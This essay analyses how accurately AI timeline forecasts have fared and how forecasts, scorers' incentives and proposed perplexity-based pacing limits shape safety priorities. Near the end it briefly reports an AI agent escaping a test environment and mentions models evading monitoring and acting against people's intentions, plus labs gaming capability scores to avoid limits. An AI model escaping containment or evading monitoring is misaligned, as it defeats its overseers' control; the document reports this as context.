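Predictions of a rapid shock to employment have mostly come from company leaders. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs to 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed, but by late 2026 nothing on that scale had appeared.

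### Were company leaders only slightly early?

Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that events would take one to three times as long as company leaders said, so a forecast of "six months" would mean six to 18 months.

Todd's rule gives forecasts a generous range, up to three times the predicted period, and most of the best-known ones can't yet fall outside it. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Tripling that one-year period gives him until the start of 2028. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests that something like this had happened at one company by October 2026. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person within about 20 months, a forecast that can't fail under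 the rule until 2029.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code is one of the few whose deadline has passed even under this rule, in September 2026. It came close for Anthropic's own code but was far off for the average company's. Leaders have also predicted some advances later than they happened. Schmidt, who no longer runs Google, was one of the few who foresaw the year's AI progress in mathematics.

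The rule does worse outside the AI laboratories and over longer periods. Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. In December 2015, Musk expected fully self-driving cars in about two years, but nearly ten years later Tesla's driverless taxis still carried an employee. Laboratory leaders who forecast the next few months may do better partly because they have already seen models that the public hasn't. If so, their accuracy is weak evidence that their dates for AGI are reliable.

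OpenAI's goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 is a good test of such a short forecast. Altman announced it in October 2025, on the day OpenAI and Microsoft published their new terms. He said OpenAI also wanted a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it might fail completely.

Whether OpenAI met the first deadline depends on what an intern has to do. In mathematics its models did far more than any intern could, solving a Millennium problem by September and making progress on hundreds of other open problems in October. But an AI research intern would mainly run experiments, and a computer can't check the value of an experiment the way it can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues reported in November that expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. OpenAI probably reached its goal for well-defined work, roughly on time,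 but the public evidence that it did so for open-ended research is weak. Altman gave no probability and no test that an outsider could apply, so supporters and critics can both dispute this conclusion.

### One in five

AI Forecast Ledger reports much worse results. By its 4 September 2026 issue, it had logged 11 forecasts and settled five, only one of which had come true.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Deadline | Verdict |
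|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 2021 | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any one person | Musk | 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Altman | 2025 | Missed |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yudkowsky | 2025 | Hit |

If Amodei's 90% arrives a year late, the ledger records the same failure as if it never arrives, while Todd counts the forecast as slightly early. Both are reasonable ways to score, but someone choosing a career or drafting a law usually needs to know how late a forecast was, which the ledger doesn't record.

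The ledger also ignores how sure people were. Its only hit comes from a bet between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had committed only to a chance above 16% that the medal would happen, and Christiano had put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for beating Christiano, but he had not said the medal was likely. Whether Hinton missed depends on the measure. He said in 2016 that it was obvious AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and the ledger grades this by the number of radiologists, which grew 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but not necessarily his claim about what AI could do.

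Five forecasts are too few to establish a success rate. If loud forecasts came true exactly half the time, a set of five would still contain one success or none about 19% of the time. These five had the earliest deadlines, so they include the claims that predicted the earliest results. AI Forecast Ledger marked three of the six open forecasts "on track", and if those come true before any others are resolved, the score will rise from one in five to four in eight. The list also changes over time. In mid-August it had 12 entries, with only one on track.

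Todd's selection has the opposite slant. He scored test results and revenue, where AI has moved fastest. Researchers usually build a new test because current models fail it, and companies then train their models to pass it, so forecasts that assume steady progress are often too low. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling of leading tests within two years of the tests' release. Most of the ledger's settled forecasts, by contrast, concern AI replacing or surpassing people at work, which depends on employers as well as on the technology. Forecasters can therefore look too cautious or too gullible, depending on whether they are scored on tests or on jobs such as radiology.

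A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the whole list of predictions beforehand. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gives each easier task an 80% chance and each harder task a 20% chance of being done by AI by the end of the year. If these probabilities are well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten tasks, so readers can check in January whether the author was too bold or too timid.

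### The scorers' own interests

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that steers people towards work on AI risk, and readers had accused him of repeating company hype in his 2025 article on AGI. His finding that almost everyone expected AI to progress too slowly supports both the charity's work and the article. But he reports his own errors, including the 7% for a Millennium problem, and his figures for FrontierMath and the time horizon agree closely with those of Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute.

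Epoch AI created FrontierMath and wrote its review with the AI Futures Project, whose scenario assumes rapid progress. AI Forecast Ledger puts a share button beside each verdict, and a celebrity's failed prediction is easy to share. The Forecasting Research Institute has the least to gain from its results. It found that superforecasters, whom its chief scientist Philip Tetlock made famous, had done worse than specialists on AI.

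Superforecasters also have a stake in forecasts of when AI will replace them. In early 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, stressed in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that they were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one AI system had overtaken the superforecasters' median on those questions. Good Judgment may have been right when it wrote, but a company in its position would be slow to report that AI had caught up.

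### How strong the incentives look

Forecasters with nothing to sell underestimated how fast AI test scores and revenue would rise, and their errors were much larger than any plausible push towards early dates. Ordinary mistakes, such as expecting a fast trend to slow down, seem to have mattered more than the rewards for sounding bold.

Forecasters also overestimated the pressure on AI companies to understate their models' capabilities. Some of the AI Digest group expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this was one reason the group's forecast was 20 points too low. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from medium to high in 2025 for models that could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did so.

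Company leaders did err in the direction that benefits them, but the size of their error is a poor measure of their bias. Suppose a leader privately expects a result in 18 months, says six because investors are listening, and progress then speeds up so that it takes nine. The public forecast is only three months off, although it was a year earlier than the leader believed. Faster-than-expected progress makes exaggerated forecasts look more accurate, and only a slower period would show how much forecasters had exaggerated.

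## How published timelines affect safety priorities

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive matter most to people who must commit money or years of work beforehand. Donors to safety research and students choosing a subject both need some idea of how long the work has to produce results. Few of them make their own forecasts, so they act on other people's, and errors in those forecasts affect their decisions.

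### A choice between two projects

Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. Project A would adapt existing safety checks to the next generation of models. It is worth 10 if AGI arrives within three years and 4 if it arrives later, when the checks will be out of date. Project B is basic research that will produce nothing usable for three years, so it is worth 0 if AGI arrives first and 10 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within three years, the expected values are

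A: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

B: 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*

A is the better choice when 16*p* is more than 6, so *p* has to be above 37.5%.

| Chance of AGI within three years | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 9.0 | B |
| 25% | 5.5 | 7.5 | B |
| 45% | 6.7 | 5.5 | A |
| 60% | 7.6 | 4.0 | A |

A donor who reads a headline about AGI in two years and treats it as certain will choose A, and will lose 2 points if the real chance of AGI by then is 25%. A donor who trusts a respectable date 20 years away will choose B. If the real chance of AGI in two years is 60%, that donor will lose 3.6 points, nearly half of what A would have achieved.

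A donor who treats the median date as certain can also choose the wrong project. If the chance of arrival within three years is 45%, A is better, but the median is more than three years away, so the donor would choose B. The invented forecaster from earlier, whose most likely year was 2028 and whose median was 2031, gave a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. For a donor choosing at the start of 2027, that makes A worth 6.4 and B worth 6.0. A donor who relied on the most likely year instead of the median would correctly choose A, but only by luck, since a small change in the payoffs would make B better. To compare the projects reliably, the donor needs the 40% probability, which neither date provides.

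The threshold also depends on how much each project would achieve if AGI came early or late. A's advantage if AGI comes early is 10 and B's advantage if it comes late is 6, so the threshold is 6/(10 + 6), or 37.5%. If few other people were preparing for an early arrival, A's advantage might be 54 instead, and the threshold would fall to 10%. Donors can therefore be right to prepare for a date they think unlikely.

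### What people did about near dates

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that Todd co-founded, announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, partly because it thought AGI could arrive by 2030. Some readers objected that people interested in global poverty or animal welfare would lose a well-known source of advice. The charity had ranked AI as a top problem for years, so the nearer date mostly strengthened an existing focus.

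In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind called it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favoured safeguards that a company could add quickly to its current training methods. MIRI also expected little time, but in January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of its own research because it doubted that researchers could solve the safety problem before AI became dangerous. Safety priorities therefore depend both on when people expect powerful AI and on which kinds of work they think can succeed quickly.

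Laboratories have also made promises based on short timelines. In July 2023, OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Partly on that basis, it set up a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. The team's leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

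In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance worried that China would carry on. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model, so a reader could naturally come away with that worry. Still, his response suggests that an early date can persuade an official that AI is urgent without persuading him to slow it down.

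### Open Philanthropy's long medians

Long timelines can also influence spending. The main dispute about this concerns Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), for years one of the largest donors to AI safety. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, used comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a brain performs, to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. She then projected when someone could afford it, with a median of about 2050.

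In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this date controlled the donor's grants and that the publicity it received drowned out people with better judgement. He makes the same complaint about a report by Joe Carlsmith, another researcher there, that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky says staff told him in person to expect funding decisions based on views like these. He compares the donor to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

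Yudkowsky asked for evidence against his view, specifically whether anyone who expected AGI in less than 30 years, or thought disaster more than 10% likely, had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that most of the donor's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios where advanced AI arrives earlier and the risk is higher. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw that work, as saying in 2016 that a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036 was an important reason for making the work such a high priority. Shlegeris thought the grants would have been very different if staff had assumed AGI was over 30 years away.

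Shah agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of the donor's view in 2020, but doubted that it had much effect on grants for technical research. He argued that people usually prefer to prepare for an early arrival because they have more influence over what happens in that case. This reasoning lowers the threshold in the two-project example. If the chance of an early arrival is 10%, preparing for it is justified only if the gain from doing so is at least nine times the loss if AGI comes late.

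Karnofsky defended the organisation's decisions more than his forecasts. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and by late 2025 he thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2031. But he says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organisation should do if transformative AI were ten, five or three years away. He also thinks some advice from people with the shortest timelines was bad, including advice to put less effort into policy and to spend money as fast as possible.

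The 2016 statement is the strongest of these replies, because Karnofsky wrote it long before anyone accused him of ignoring short timelines. It shows that the possibility of AI arriving early influenced the budget. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity, as Shlegeris conceded. Yudkowsky also argues that money offered "just in case" encourages researchers to write papers that suit a relaxed donor. Shah recalls that when he worked at a university laboratory the donor funded, one of the donor's staff refused to tell him their opinion on a question so that grantees wouldn't copy it. Researchers may have copied the donor's views anyway, but Shah thinks they would have done so more out of respect for the staff's thinking than for money.

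There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy cared about looking respectable. A commenter noted that it considered granting MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the smallest amount, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. Yudkowsky also points to a later contest for essays challenging Open Philanthropy's opinions on AI, in which he says all the prize money went to arguments for later timelines or lower risk, though the judges may simply have found those essays better. Its caution had limits, since it gave MIRI much more in later years, including about $7.7 million in 2020.

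Everyone in this dispute had something at stake. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which wanted the money. Shlegeris's organisation and Shah's former laboratory received some of it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, was defending his own record.

Yudkowsky has been more accurate than Cotra about how fast AI would improve, but Cotra's date is still open. She was forecasting an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which hasn't happened. One commenter also held Yudkowsky to dates he had half-jokingly given. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter thought Cotra would turn out closer to the truth if AI able to replace humanity came after 2037. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing wrong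 numbers. But a donor still has to choose between options, and that choice depends on an estimate even if no one states it.

### Reconsidering in 2028

People who warn that advanced AI will arrive soon also risk their credibility if the predicted date passes uneventfully. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted to the forum LessWrong in June 2025, longtime member Valentine proposed that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when he wrote, people worried about AI should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level.

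Valentine accepted that the danger was real and supported the warnings then under way. But he thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into giving money or joining the work, which had left many of them exhausted. He suspected that some of the fear came from private pain that good news about AI would not relieve. He also expected people to explain it away if 2028 was uneventful, since supporters of AI 2027 could say that the warning had worked.

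Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the 2028 date because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and few of them therefore expected anything terrible by 2028. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one of the people behind AI 2027, evidently Kokotajlo, responded to the suspicion that the group had chosen a near date to frighten people. He said he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he now saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

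If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028, how much a reader should change their mind depends on how confident the forecasts were. Suppose a reader in 2025 considers a fast view and a slow view equally likely to be right, and the slow view gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the start of 2028. If the fast view gives 20%, AGI's absence should lower the reader's confidence in that view from 50% to about 45%. If the fast view gives 80%, confidence should fall to about 17%. A reader who reads the title "AI 2027" as a confident forecast will therefore lose far more trust than the authors' probabilities justify.

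Valentine's condition now looks unlikely to hold. Since he wrote, AI has solved famous mathematical problems, and METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Even if AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, few people will think AI is much the same as it was in mid-2025.

### GPT-5 as a verdict on AGI

Some officials judged AI forecasts wrong before the forecast dates had passed. Altman introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to a PhD-level expert in any subject, and many users found it disappointing. Two days after the launch, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved.

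GPT-5 had not contradicted any prominent forecast. AI 2027 didn't forecast even a superhuman coder until March 2027. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 less than four months earlier. That implies a doubling roughly every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland did move their medians to later dates that summer, but only by a year or two.

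Altman had raised expectations for GPT-5, but people who warned about AI suffered much of the damage when it fell short. OpenAI recovered from the disappointing launch by releasing a better model, while researchers who had been asking officials to prepare for AGI couldn't so easily get those officials to listen again.

### False alarms and late warnings

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where false alarms were more common. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher. This was about as large as the effect of giving people more time to take shelter, so forecasters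 couldn't save lives simply by warning more freely.

The survey evidence is less clear. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter, and people generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People may give survey answers that make them look better, and the areas that Simmons and Sutter compared may differ in ways they couldn't measure.

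Both studies probably understate the problem for AI in one respect, because responding to a tornado warning takes less than an hour in a basement, while responding to a warning about AGI may require someone to change career or a government to restrain an industry. They may overstate it in another respect. Tornado warnings in the United States come from one official service and expire within the hour, so people see most of the failures, but few people keep track of AGI dates.

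Warning too late is also harmful, and has become more so as progress has sped up. OpenAI has published a measure of this pace called perplexity, which shows how uncertain a language model is when it predicts text, the task it learns in the first stage of training, called pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower figure is better.

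*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, so the recent rate depends on a few points from one company.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that he expected further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one, less time than most governments need to write a rule. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,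 Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Officials who wait for clear evidence may therefore get it late.

A warning can be right even when the event is unlikely, because failing to warn can do more harm than a false alarm. If it would do 20 times as much harm, warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of the event is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But people who give a 5% chance should publish that number. They will then have little to take back if nothing happens, whereas someone who put a specific year in the headline would have to explain why the prediction failed.

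### When a high score brings duties

A laboratory usually gains from a high capability score, but it gains from a low one if a high score would require it to stop or add safeguards. A company that entered 27 equally good versions of a model on Chatbot Arena could raise its score by choosing the one that scored highest by luck. A company that had to stay under a limit could just as easily choose the lowest-scoring version and score about two standard deviations too low.

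In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that would create this incentive. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested comparing companies' models by perplexity and using the results in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures although they would help competitors see where it stood. A week later Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits and pass each one only after showing they had enough safeguards, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They wanted shared rules so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and they said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to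 a company that broke it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly right but preferred it to counting computing power, because companies are learning to get better models from the same amount of computing.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three problems with relying on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

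Loss is a result of pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

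Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse by changing how it trains, without weakening the finished model. For example, if the test used code, a company might leave some code out of pretraining and train on it later. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that flaws in some of its training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

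In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the leading edge (plausible range 35–75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the best private models, but if it is, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

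Limits on computing power would similarly tempt companies to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would still work if companies renamed their projects to avoid it, in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* The safest definition would count everything a company does as capability work, but that would also restrict its safety research. They propose a narrower definition that errs toward counting harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up AI.

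Kaplan has an interest in where the limits fall, because he works for OpenAI's main competitor. But he also wants companies to track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would make a limit harder to escape. In August, Anthropic was already describing the research speedup more modestly in public than in its private estimate. Outsiders would struggle to check such an estimate, since METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic had asked it to withhold could support several interpretations.

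Companies don't always give in to the temptation to understate the danger from their models. OpenAI raised its own danger rating in 2025, though most forecasters had expected it not to. But OpenAI was applying rules it had written and could change. Under a binding limit shared with competitors, a high rating could hurt a company much more.

A timeline can also trigger duties. OpenAI's charter gives it a duty to help a competitor that is within two years of AGI. If OpenAI wanted to avoid that duty, it would have a reason to say that its competitors were three years away.
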